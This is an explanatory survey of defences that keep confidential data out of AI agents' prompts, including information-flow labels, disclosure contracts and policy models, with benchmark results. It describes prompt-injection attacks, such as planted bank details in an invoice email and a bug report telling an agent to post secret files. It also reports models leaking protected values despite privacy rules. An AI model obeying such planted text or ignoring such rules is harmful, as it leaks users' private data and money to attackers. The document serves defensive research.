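A company can correct a broker's mistake more easily when the broker wrongly withholds content than when it wrongly admits it. If the broker withholds an invoice, the user notices and can ask for it. Since July, Copilot has made this easier by showing a standard message that an organizational policy restricted some content (Microsoft, 2026). If the broker lets an account number into a prompt, the model provider receives a copy, and the user may never find out.

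That is a good reason to withhold by default, but only for sources that often contain confidential data. A broker could withhold unlabeled text from the accounts system and the payroll database while admitting public web pages and product manuals. It could then check whatever it admits with a detector. This would keep the private note out of the prompt, along with its warning about the damaged goods, so the warning would be missed unless a person read the note before approving the invoice.

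## How is a task's permitted scope written down, and who writes it?

A label marks the vendor's bank account number as confidential, but the payment service still has to receive it. The broker therefore also needs the task's scope: which data may go to whom, for what purpose and for how long. Someone has to write this down in a form that software can check. Much of the work on this problem starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes as the standard framework for such questions.

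### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, ties privacy to the norms of a particular setting. Patients expect their doctor to know a diagnosis but don't expect their employer to learn it, although the information is the same. The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
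- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the sender shares it

A flow is proper only if all five fit the norms of the setting. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a postal address, which an agent may need for a delivery but has no reason to include in a product-support request. The agent has access to the address in both cases, so access alone doesn't settle whether it may pass the address on. Similarly, the accounts assistant's permission to open the invoice doesn't entitle the approver to the account number.

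Dong and colleagues tested whether models respect this difference when nothing outside the model enforces it. They gave five DeepSeek and Claude models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a tool call that drafts a product offer. In most sessions, they also planted a memo stating that the offer required these details. The prompt contained a privacy rule in 90 sessions, and the models still copied protected values into the tool call in 40 of them. The strictest version of the rule banned all four values and was written to override any memo. The two DeepSeek models leaked nothing under that version, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. With six sessions per model and rule, the test is too small to rank models, but it does show that models may not follow a scope written into the prompt, so the broker has to enforce it.

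The norms used in contextual integrity have to come from outside the theory. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes how Barth and colleagues expressed the theory in formal logic, using norms from legislation as input. Later researchers surveyed people about which information flows they found appropriate. A broker needs more specific rules for the task at hand.

### The Minimum-Necessary Communication contract

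Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, write these rules as a contract attached to each disclosure. MNC stands for Minimum-Necessary Communication, a protocol for systems in which several agents share work. A contract has six parts:

*c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ)*

- *p* is the purpose.
- *r* is the recipient.
- *F* is the set of fields that the disclosure may contain.
- *ℓ* is its lifetime.
- *φ* is the set of permitted onward destinations, including logs.
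- *μ* is 1 if an agent may write the disclosure to memory and 0 if not.

The contract's recipient and information type come directly from contextual integrity, and most of its other parts state the conditions of sharing. The contract has no entry for the subject, so an application that handles several people's records has to keep them apart another way, such as with separate field names.

The broker, which Xu and colleagues call a reference monitor, checks every operation against the contract. Before releasing data, it checks the recipient, purpose, fields, channel and time. An agent can forward the data only to a destination in *φ* and can save it only if *μ* is 1. When an agent later reads the data from memory, the broker repeats the checks on recipient, purpose and lifetime.

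Agents also summarize and combine what they receive, so the contract has to cover anything made from a disclosure. If *F′*, *φ′*, *ℓ′* and *μ′* belong to the derived data, then

*F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ*

Derived data may keep the scope of its source or narrow it, but never widen it. If a contract forbids storing an invoice in memory, the agent may not store a summary of it either. The broker can apply this rule only if it can trace text to its source, which is harder once a model has reworded the text.

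#### Choosing the least risky disclosure

A message can satisfy its contract and still contain more than the recipient needs, so MNC has the broker choose among several possible disclosures. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a scheduling agent knows when a user is free and why, but another agent, the coordinator, needs only a meeting time.

1. The application generates a short list of candidates, such as a full explanation, a redacted summary, a statement that a certain slot works, or one selected slot.
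2. A validator removes every candidate that breaks the contract or leaves the coordinator unable to do its job.
3. A risk function estimates how much each remaining candidate would reveal.
4. The broker releases the candidate with the lowest risk.

Here the coordinator would get the selected slot but not the reason. "Minimum" means the minimum among the listed candidates, so MNC won't find a safer alternative that the developer didn't think of.

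Small disclosures can also add up. One busy Tuesday reveals little about a person, but three months of busy Tuesdays may suggest medical treatment. An extended version of MNC charges each disclosure *d* for the risk it adds to the history *H* of earlier ones:

*ΔR(d) = max{0, r̂(H ⊕ d) − r̂(H)}*

Here *r̂* is the estimated risk and *H ⊕ d* is the history with *d* added. The broker rejects a disclosure if its charge exceeds a limit, *ε*, or if the sum of all charges would exceed a total budget, *B*. A disclosure that adds no risk has a charge of zero. The budget is only as reliable as the risk estimate, which can come from hand-written rules or a trained model.

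When no candidate is both sufficient and safe enough, MNC can hand the private computation to a trusted component, the only one that Xu and colleagues call a broker. The broker processes the private data and returns only an authorized receipt, such as a confirmation that it has booked the meeting, or a failure code. If no broker is available, the system declines to disclose anything or asks the user.

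### A contract for the invoice

Xu and colleagues write contracts for messages, tool calls, logs and memory. A broker can treat a prompt in the same way, with the model as the recipient. Each contract names one purpose and one recipient, so the invoice task needs three:

| Part | Prompt | Approver | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prepare the approval request | Approve the invoice | Pay the invoice |
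| Recipient | The assistant's model | The approver | The payment service |
| Allowed fields | Vendor name, amount, due date | Vendor name, amount, due date | Account number, amount |
| Lifetime | Until the approver decides | Until the approver decides | One day after approval |
| Onward destinations | The approver | None | None |
| Write to memory | No | No | No |

The **vendor name** enters the prompt because the assistant has to say whose invoice it is.

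The prompt also includes the exact amount, although a stricter author could leave it out. If the assistant only has to pick the right approver, "under $5,000" would be enough, and the broker could insert the exact figure into the request afterward.

The due date helps the assistant and the approver judge how urgent the invoice is. The payment service doesn't need the date if the company pays right after approval.

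The account number stays out of the prompt. The broker takes it from its own store and sends it to the payment service once the approver has agreed. If the approver wants the last four digits to compare with the vendor's file, the assistant can't pass them on, because they derive from a value that may go only to the payment service. Whoever writes the contract would have to add "last four digits" to the approver's allowed fields, which would be a declassification, a deliberate release of part of a confidential value.

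None of the contracts include the private note, so the broker withholds it, including any warning it contains about damaged goods. The author could partly fix this by allowing one more field in the prompt, a yes or no for whether the note reports a problem. The broker would work out the answer privately, and a person would read the note if the answer was yes. The broker would need to be able to interpret free text, and the vendor who writes the note could influence the answer.

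The key to the payment service also needs a scope. Because no model has to read the key, this scope should limit what the broker may do with it.

The lifetime is the hardest part of the prompt's contract to enforce. After the approver decides, the broker can leave the vendor name and the amount out of later prompts, but it can't recall the copies the model provider already has.

### How MNC performed

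The main test ran 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private information have to coordinate, on each of three small open-weight models. Xu and colleagues had five automated attackers guess a private fact from the public result alone, and then again with the internal messages, tool calls, logs and memory added. The gain in accuracy shows how much the internal traffic revealed:

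*gain = accuracy with internal traffic − accuracy with the public result only*

In a separate set of paired tests, the released text stayed the same while agents tried to forward it, write it to an external log, save it in persistent memory and retrieve it after it had expired. The last column of the table shows how often these forbidden uses succeeded.

| Method | Tasks completed | Strongest attacker's gain | Forbidden uses that succeeded |
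|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 37.3% | 32.6 points | 97.6% |
| Short receipt, no enforcement | 52.8% | 3.5 points | 95.4% |
| Rewritten text, no enforcement | 32.5% | 6.3 points | 99.9% |
| Plain monitor | 40.2% | 24.6 points | 0.8% |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 points | 0.4% |
| MNC with budget | 47.3% | 2.6 points | 0.4% |
| MNC with budget and private computation | 37.8% | 1.7 points | 0.3% |

The 99.9% follows almost directly from the design of the test. A program that only rewrites a message can't control it after it is sent, so nearly every later misuse succeeds. The plain monitor is a better comparison. It stopped nearly as many forbidden uses as MNC did, so most of that benefit comes from having any enforcement, but attackers still gained 24.6 points from the content of the messages. The short receipt revealed little in its text but didn't control where the text went. MNC did well at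 both limiting what the text revealed and controlling its use, and it still delivered 99.6% of the permitted messages.

The completion rates are harder to interpret because the models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and failed most tasks even with full sharing. Current models could give quite different results. Blocking forbidden uses should depend much less on the model, because software outside the model determines which uses are allowed.

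Lowering the budget improves privacy but can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In a separate test, agents completed 42.1% of tasks at the smallest budget, 0.1, and the strongest attacker gained 1.2 points. At a budget of 1.0, these figures rose to 56.7% and 4.8 points. Doubling the budget to 2.0 raised the attacker's gain to 6.2 points without helping agents complete more tasks. Xu and colleagues recommend 0.5, at which agents completed 54.8% of tasks and the attacker gained 3.5 points.

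Xu and colleagues built 400 cases in which the recipient needs evidence derived from private data, so a bare receipt isn't always enough. In these cases, adding private computation to the budgeted version raised completion from 64.1% to 80.4% and cut the share of cases with forbidden exposure from 2.9% to 1.6%. In the main test, however, the same addition lowered completion from 47.3% to 37.8%. The coordinator often failed to continue its plan when it had only a receipt. Xu and colleagues counted 293 such planning failures, compared with 102 for basic MNC. Private computation therefore seems best kept as a fallback for tasks that can't use a simpler disclosure.

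### Who writes the scope?

MNC assumes that a suitable contract already exists. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) sorts existing defenses by where a task's permissions come from, which may be the application's developer, an administrator, the user or a language model.

An application's developers can write the scope because they know its data formats and the steps of its workflow. In MNC, the application or its policy authority issues the contracts, and the receiving agent has no say in them. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, likewise has the application install the rules for a user's task and prevents the agent from changing them. This suits a routine like invoice approval, where the same five fields arrive every time, but not a general assistant whose next task nobody has foreseen. A monitor also can't enforce a requirement that was left out of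 the rules.

**Administrators** know the company's rules, but they write for all tasks at once, so their rules tend to be too broad for any single task. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls. In one test under attack, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named in the request. The written policy didn't forbid this, so the check let it through. A rule about recipients alone can't detect such a leak, because the recipient is acceptable and the problem is the type of information sent. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts the rules and an administrator reviews them before use. The system also uses records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict.

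**Users can set the scope when asked.** They know what they meant and can decide about values that no rule covers. GAAP relies on their permission before it shares data with a model provider. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) examines each value in a proposed tool call and keeps it, hides it or, if the case is unclear, asks the user. For a hotel booking, it wouldn't silently copy a home address from the user's profile, even if the form has a field for it. It acts after the model has seen the data, but a broker could make the same three-way choice before a value enters a prompt.

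On 120 synthetic tasks with four models, Fu and Fu measured how often the system silently sent values that it should have hidden or asked about. The rate fell from 84% to 9% on standard tasks and from 76% to 6% on high-risk ones. The system asked the user about roughly a fifth of all values. Many of these questions were unnecessary, and they made up 39% of the remaining errors. Values that the system withheld too cautiously made up another 43%. A simulated user who approved everything completed 97.1% of the standard tasks, and one who refused everything completed 92.9%, so most of the questions concerned values that the tasks could do without. The study didn't involve real users, who may start approving requests without reading them if they face many needless ones.

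A language model can write rules for a task that nobody anticipated, in seconds or minutes. An attacker could influence those rules, so several systems restrict what the model can read. *ToolFence* (2026) gives it only the user's authenticated request and descriptions of the tools, and requires evidence in the request for any permission to change something. *ClawGuard* (2026) instructs its model to omit every permission the task doesn't require and to have the user confirm the action in doubtful cases.

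### How Trident's policy model works

In *Trident* (2026), an administrator, a model and the user all help define a task's permitted scope. The system splits the agent into three models. A planner chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text, a data model reads that text but has no permissions, and a policy model writes the rules. A monitor that contains no model checks everything the three produce.

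The policy model receives the user's request, the administrator's rules and the tool definitions. It never receives tool results, the planner's proposals or the monitor's refusals. An attacker could influence even the planner's proposals, because they depend on answers about untrusted data. The policy model receives more only if the user asks to change the rules, in which case it is also given that instruction and the earlier rules.

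The main example in *Trident* resembles the invoice case. A manager, Jane, forwards a caterer's email containing an invoice and some requests, and the user asks the agent to take care of them and pay from the team account. The rules come in layers:

1. The administrator's root policy applies to every task. It allows payments of up to $5,000 to vendors on file, among other things.
2. The policy model writes a ceiling for this task, with one payment and messages only to Jane and one vendor contact.
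3. It also writes the initial rules, which let the agent read Jane's email and reply to her but not yet pay anyone.
4. It selects a template from the administrator's library: one payment of up to $5,000 to account *θ*, provided that *θ* comes from a vendor record on file.
5. The monitor checks that the initial rules and every possible use of the template stay within the ceiling, and that the ceiling stays within the root policy.
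6. When the agent looks up the caterer in the vendor records, the monitor fills in *θ* and activates the payment rule.

If the email contains a planted line with new bank details, the payment fails because the account number came from the email and not from a vendor record. The policy model could write this rule without the caterer's name or any advance information about the attack.

A call that the task's rules don't cover goes to the user if the root policy permits it. The number of these requests roughly measures how often the rules were too narrow. In tests with four models on 45 tasks that depend on untrusted content, *Trident* reports 0.91 to 1.25 requests per attacked run. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of these requests showed the attacker's action, and most were for steps that the task itself required. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark whose tasks depend less on untrusted content, the rate was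 0.47 to 0.58. These figures undercount the cases where the rules were too narrow, because the monitor approves an uncovered call without asking the user when all the call's inputs are trusted.

Under narrow rules, agents complete fewer tasks if the user is willing to approve only a few requests. With at most one approval per run, the agents completed 48.1% to 59.2% of the attacked runs on the 45 tasks, compared with 54.2% to 74.2% without a limit.

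The alternative, used by an earlier system called Progent, is to let the rule-writing model read tool results and update its rules. In the tests by *Trident*, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of these runs when the user approved every update. Attacks on Trident succeeded in at most 4.8% when the user approved every request. When users rejected each request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on Trident succeeded on these tasks. Real users would probably fall somewhere in between.

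Trident's guarantees concern what an attacker can make the agent do, but don't cover confidentiality. A source counts as trusted if no attacker can write to it. The user's private files may therefore count as trusted, in which case their contents go straight into the planner's prompt. To control when confidential data re-enters a prompt, the rules would also need confidentiality labels, which *Trident* mentions as a possible extension.

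### When nobody knows what the task will need

Whoever writes the scope faces the objection that a scope written at the start can't list what becomes known only from the data. *Privacy Conductor* notes that nobody knows in advance which documents an agent will open. *Say Something Else* (2026) adds that users can't be expected to specify every sensitive detail beforehand. The writer therefore has to guess, and may block legitimate work by setting the scope too narrowly or lose the protection by setting it too broadly.

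Templates work well when the form of an action is known and only a value is missing, as with the caterer's account. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2026) take a similar approach in *Sapien*, using rules that refer to earlier results. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", their policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, fixes the vendor as Acme and accepts only an amount that appears in the list. The model that writes the policy doesn't need the amount.

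If even the form of the action is unknown, Sapien can leave a gap in the policy. For example, if a user asks an agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list, the initial policy allows the agent only to read that page. The policy model then reads the list and writes rules for those tasks. This breaks the separation from outside data, but Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the instructions to that page, as if its text were part of the request. That is reasonable for a list that only the user can edit, but much riskier for a stranger's email, because an attacker's additions would become rules too.

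Their tests also show that rules come out too tight because the policy model can't see the data and makes wrong assumptions about it. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database entry read "London Luxury". Other policies were based on too literal a reading of the request or left out a tool that the agent needed for reading.

The effect of a block depended on whether the agent had another way to proceed. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, Sapien blocked 233 calls over 108 tasks, and the agent recovered from 84% of these blocks within one retry. Blocks were much rarer on the shorter AgentDojo tasks, with 54 in 388 runs, but only 17 were followed by a permitted call. Most of the blocked calls were the one action that the task required, such as a payment update. Still, the agent completed only one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks with Sapien than without any policy,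 so narrow rules need not make an assistant much less useful.

However, these policies mainly restrict actions. Sapien often leaves read-only tools unrestricted to avoid blocking legitimate searches, but reading is how confidential content gets into a prompt. To prevent re-entry, a broker needs equally specific rules for what it returns, and the tests don't show how many tasks could still be completed under those rules.

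Some requests leave the task to be defined by the data the agent reads. *Trident* acknowledges that if a user writes "do what Jane's email says", no policy can reliably separate Jane's wishes from text that an attacker has added. The only safe option then is to ask the user.

A deeper objection is that rules may not be able to capture what is appropriate to share. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that attempts to apply contextual integrity usually encode fixed norms from laws, surveys or the researchers' own judgment, while the theory concerns social roles and values that change. This is a serious problem for an assistant that handles someone's whole private life, but it matters less for an accounts department, which already decides who may see bank details.

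## How does a broker decide, result by result, what the model may see?

Once an accounts department has decided who may see bank details, its broker has to apply that decision to every tool result. FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, does this by comparing labels before anything enters the prompt. No language model takes part in the comparison, so planted text can't change its outcome.

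### How labels combine

However the broker obtains its labels, a confidentiality label in FIDES can be a set of permitted readers. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a text made from both:

*{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}*

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels, and ∩ for the readers common to both sets. Combining labels can remove readers but never add any.

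FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. A mixture of the two counts as untrusted. Each field of a tool result can have its own pair of labels.

The prompt also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. Whatever the model writes gets the label of the whole prompt, even if it used only one line. This rule is crude, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem, and the safe assumption is that every input influenced the output. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, which looks for the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, but FIDES doesn't use it.

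One confidential item in the prompt restricts every later action. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, the label of anything it writes is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. It can't reply to Marco without approval, even if the reply doesn't mention sales. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply to him.

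An agent that reads a few dozen emails from different people will soon have a prompt that only its user may read, so it can hardly send anything to anyone on its own.

### The hiding rule

FIDES avoids this by keeping the more restrictive data out of the prompt. When a tool returns a result, the broker does the following:

1. It compares the result's label with the prompt's current label.
2. If the result is more restrictive, the broker stores it with its label and puts a reference ID in the prompt. (FIDES calls these IDs variables.)
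3. If the result is not more restrictive but contains several fields, the broker repeats the comparison for each field.
4. It adds whatever passes the comparison to the prompt as ordinary text.
5. When the model later uses a reference ID in a tool call, the broker resolves it to the stored value and checks that value's label.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, a system for agents that use a web browser, write the comparison as a single condition. If *R* stands for a set of readers, the broker hides a field when

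*R(prompt) ⊄ R(field), or the prompt is trusted and the field is untrusted*

The model sees a confidential field only if everyone who may read the prompt may also read the field. Adding such a field leaves the prompt's label unchanged, so it places no new restrictions on the agent's later actions. According to Costa and colleagues, the simpler design of hiding every tool result is no more secure and deprives the model of useful information.

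### The invoice, step by step

Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to get the $4,200 invoice approved and then pay it. The invoice is in the company's accounts system, where staff have checked every field except the vendor's note:

| Field | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor name, amount, due date | Clerk, approver, payment service | Trusted |
| Account number | Clerk, payment service | Trusted |
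| Private note | Clerk | Untrusted |

FIDES normally labels the user's request as public, and the hiding rule would then withhold all five of these fields because none is public. But Costa and colleagues allow other starting labels, and here the company uses one that matches the people and services involved in the task.

1. The clerk makes the request. The prompt's label is {clerk, approver, payment service}, trusted.
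2. The assistant reads the invoice. The broker adds the vendor name, amount and due date to the prompt. The approver may not read the account number or the note, so the broker stores them as `#account` and `#note`. The prompt's label stays the same.
3. The assistant writes to the approver. Its text has the prompt's label, which includes the approver, so the broker sends the message.
4. The company's approval system returns "approved", with the same label as the prompt. The label again stays the same.
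5. The assistant proposes to pay $4,200 to `#account`. The amount has the label {clerk, approver, payment service} and the account number has {clerk, payment service}. The payment service is in both sets, so the broker resolves the reference ID and makes the payment.
6. The payment service returns a confirmation that quotes the account number. A tool's result inherits the labels of the values that went into the call, which here gives {clerk, payment service}. The broker stores the confirmation as `#confirmation`, and the prompt's label still hasn't changed.

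In step 6, the broker keeps an echoed account number out of the prompt without having to recognize it, but this also prevents the model from seeing whether the payment went through.

If the broker had put the account number into the prompt in step 2, the prompt's label would have shrunk to {clerk, payment service}. The broker would then have blocked the message to the approver in step 3, even though the message contains only things the approver may read.

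The labels in this example are slightly looser than the contract in the previous section, which gave the payment service only the account number and the amount. If the payment service couldn't read the vendor name, adding the name to the prompt would remove the service from the prompt's label. The "$4,200" that the model types in step 5 would inherit that label, and the broker would stop the payment. The company would then have to pass the amount by reference ID too, or ask the clerk to approve the payment.

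### Two ways to look inside a reference ID

Many tasks need only the steps above, because the assistant can pass a stored value along without knowing what it is. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same tool calls would solve it whatever the data is, as with forwarding three emails. Creating a calendar event only if one of those emails contains a meeting request is data-dependent, because the emails have to be read before the agent can choose its next step.

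The model can inspect a reference ID directly. The broker then puts the stored value into the prompt and combines the value's label with the prompt's label. If the assistant inspects `#note`, the prompt becomes untrusted and only the clerk may read it. From then on, the broker would block both the message to the approver and the payment.

The model can also send a question to a quarantined model, a separate model without tools that reads the stored value. The broker stores the answer under a new reference ID. The answer inherits the combined label of everything the quarantined model read, so an attacker can't use that model to turn untrusted text into trusted text, as *SPA* (2026) explains for a similar design.

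In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The broker stores the hotel's ratings and reviews, and the quarantined model summarizes them and checks whether the rating is high enough. The agent inspects only the result of that check, "true", and makes the reservation. Its final message to the user contains a reference ID in place of the summary, and the application can fill in the text without another model call.

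A fixed answer format limits how much the agent learns. A yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three, while free text has no such limit. FIDES therefore adds the format to the label, so a company can write a policy that accepts an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. In the invoice case, the quarantined model could answer the previous section's yes-or-no question about the private note, and the answer would count as a small declassification under the policy.

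The limit applies to each answer separately, so several answers together can reveal more than it allows. If an assistant can ask any number of yes-or-no questions about a ten-digit account number, 34 answers are enough to reveal all of it.

A short answer can also be wrong, because an attacker who wrote the stored text can influence it even when a fixed format keeps instructions out of the prompt. Zverev and colleagues tested this kind of attack on UCM, an earlier defense that shows the agent fixed-format answers, such as a number or a choice from a list, but doesn't restrict what it does afterward. UCM stopped every planted instruction, but attacks that planted false data the task relied on succeeded in 43.3% to 63.3% of runs, depending on the model. These rates are rough because they come from only six scenarios.

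### When FIDES checks, and where it doesn't

FIDES applies two rules to tool calls. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted prompt. Data may go only to recipients included in its label.

For tools that send data, such as email, Costa and colleagues mostly required only one of the two rules to hold in their tests. If the prompt is trusted, no attacker can have influenced the decision, so they assume the user wants the data sent even if the recipient isn't in the label. This stops attackers, but in the invoice case the broker would still let a model that has read only trusted records send `#account` to the approver by accident. A company that worries about such accidents should require both rules.

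Neither rule covers what the broker sends to the model. FIDES treats the model and its provider as trusted, so by default it checks policy only before tool calls. If the assistant inspects `#account`, the account number goes to the model provider in the next prompt. The inspection restricts what the assistant may do later, but nothing prevents this disclosure.

If the prompt itself counts as a disclosure, the broker needs another check. At each step, FIDES's planner, the part that keeps the history and assembles the prompts, chooses to query the model, call a tool or finish. Costa and colleagues point out that the broker can check policy as soon as the planner has chosen, which would cover model queries too. The condition for a query would be

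*model provider ∈ R(prompt)*

where ∈ means "is one of". The company would treat the provider as one more reader and add it to the prompt's starting label. The hiding rule would then withhold every field that the provider may not read.

The broker should refuse an inspection before it adds the value to the history, because otherwise it will have a history it isn't allowed to send. It also has to check queries to the quarantined model, which receives the raw value. Costa and colleagues used the same model for planning and for quarantined queries, so in their setup the account number would reach the same provider either way. *SPA* sets no policy on the quarantined model because that model can't call tools or affect anything outside. That is reasonable only if whoever runs the model is allowed to see the data. A company could run the quarantined model on its own machines and leave the planning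 to an outside provider.

Microsoft's released version of FIDES doesn't include such a check. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. By default, it hides untrusted results from the model, but not confidential ones. In Microsoft's example, an attacker writes a bug report telling the agent to read a file of secrets and post it publicly. The framework lets the agent read the file, so the secrets enter the prompt, and it blocks only the public comment.

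The defaults for unlabeled data have a similar gap. According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework treats a tool's unlabeled output as untrusted and public. Treating it as untrusted is a cautious choice against planted instructions, but an unlabeled customer record also counts as public when the agent tries to send it somewhere.

### How FIDES did on AgentDojo

Most of this work uses the AgentDojo benchmark, which *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests in four simulated settings: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. A security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker, and places the attacker's instructions where outside text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that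 success is determined by the final state of the simulated setting, such as whether money moved, rather than by a model's judgment.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They compared it with a basic agent that tracks labels and obeys the same policies but puts every result into the prompt. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

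| Setting | Basic agent, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic agent, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

On average, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. Travel was the exception because the policies allow many travel tools to run on untrusted data, so hiding that data brought little benefit and gave the model more chances to make mistakes. GPT-4o often mixed up reference IDs or failed to use the quarantined model. The better results with o1 suggest that much of the lost performance came from the models' weaknesses, and both models are now far behind the best ones.

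Other failures were deliberate. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

With no defense, 152 attacks on the GPT-4o agent succeeded. With the policies on, none succeeded after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged, such as tool calls that the broker had already blocked. With hiding but no policies, 21 attacks still succeeded, because the model could inspect a reference ID, read the planted text and follow it.

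These tests don't show how many tasks an agent can complete when the broker keeps confidential values out of its prompt, because the broker hid only untrusted fields and relied on the checks on tool calls to protect confidential data. Costa and colleagues also left out the software that forces the quarantined model's answers into a fixed format, because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly predictable. Costa and colleagues count only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with just over 40% in banking and Slack. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a newer benchmark in the same style, but every task requires the agent to adapt its plan to what it finds, so hiding results should reduce task success more there.

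### Planning around the rules

In FIDES, the model isn't given the policies, so it may inspect a stored email unnecessarily, with no warning that doing so will prevent it from making a payment. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called Prudentia, which gives the model the labels and each tool's policy. Before inspecting a value, the model must state why it needs the value and which tools it will call next. It can then finish the restricted actions first or find a way to avoid the inspection.

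Prudentia also lets the user endorse a stored value, which means declaring it trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items that each require an action with consequences, the user can read and endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues decided against an equivalent for confidentiality, so the user can't declare a private value free to share. They argue that whether private data may be released depends too much on the situation, so the user has to approve each disclosure separately.

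They also changed what the tests measure. Earlier studies compared a protected agent that never asks the user with an unprotected one that acts freely, which made protection look expensive. In practice, companies make unprotected agents ask before they act. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how often each agent has to ask, and define

*TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k requests to the user) / (all tasks)*

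TCR stands for task completion rate, and TCR@0 is the share of tasks that an agent completes entirely on its own. The next table compares FIDES and Prudentia on AgentDojo. The last two columns show the total requests across all completed tasks in one pass through the benchmark.

| Model | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, Prudentia | Requests, FIDES | Requests, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
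| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many requests as FIDES and completed slightly more tasks overall, 80.0% against 78.9%. An agent that must ask before every consequential action completed only 35.1% without asking. Prudentia made things worse with GPT-4o, the only one of the four models that isn't a reasoning model. Kolluri and colleagues found that reasoning models handle the extra machinery better.

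Users may also make better decisions when they get fewer requests. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the number of requests grows. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user approves whatever a successful task needs and stops every attack, so their results don't show how a tired user would behave.

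Planning adds to Prudentia's cost. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia, depending on the setting, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES and about 1 cent or less for an agent that tracks labels but hides nothing. Like FIDES in its tests, Prudentia hides only untrusted data, so it makes fewer requests mostly because it handles planted instructions better.

### Extending the rule to confidential data

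Two systems from late 2026 apply the same labels more widely. Kim and colleagues built Flowsh for agents that run commands on a computer, where a broker can't tell in advance what a command will read. Flowsh tracks the files and websites each command uses and gives the output their combined label. If a command reads 200 invoices to count them, the count gets the combined label of all 200. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asks the user whenever it can't guarantee safety, Flowsh cut these requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office-type work and 22.5 on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively.

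SPIDES uses the full hiding rule, so it withholds confidential content as well as untrusted content. On a shopping page, for example, the agent sees the product and its price but gets reference IDs in place of a customer review and the user's saved card. The owners of trusted websites have to label these parts of their pages, and few have any reason to do so yet.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with five 2026 models on 28 linked websites. In the attacks that planted instructions, they let the attacker dictate the model's actions whenever those instructions reached it. SPIDES stopped all 56 attacks. Without protection, more than half of the attacks succeeded against each model's agent. When the user approved every request, SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks and made an average of 1.84 requests per completed task.

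Hiding confidential data sometimes improved task completion. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67.1% of tasks with SPIDES and about 58% without protection, partly because hiding login details from the prompt reduced the number of tasks that ended when the provider's safety filters blocked a response.

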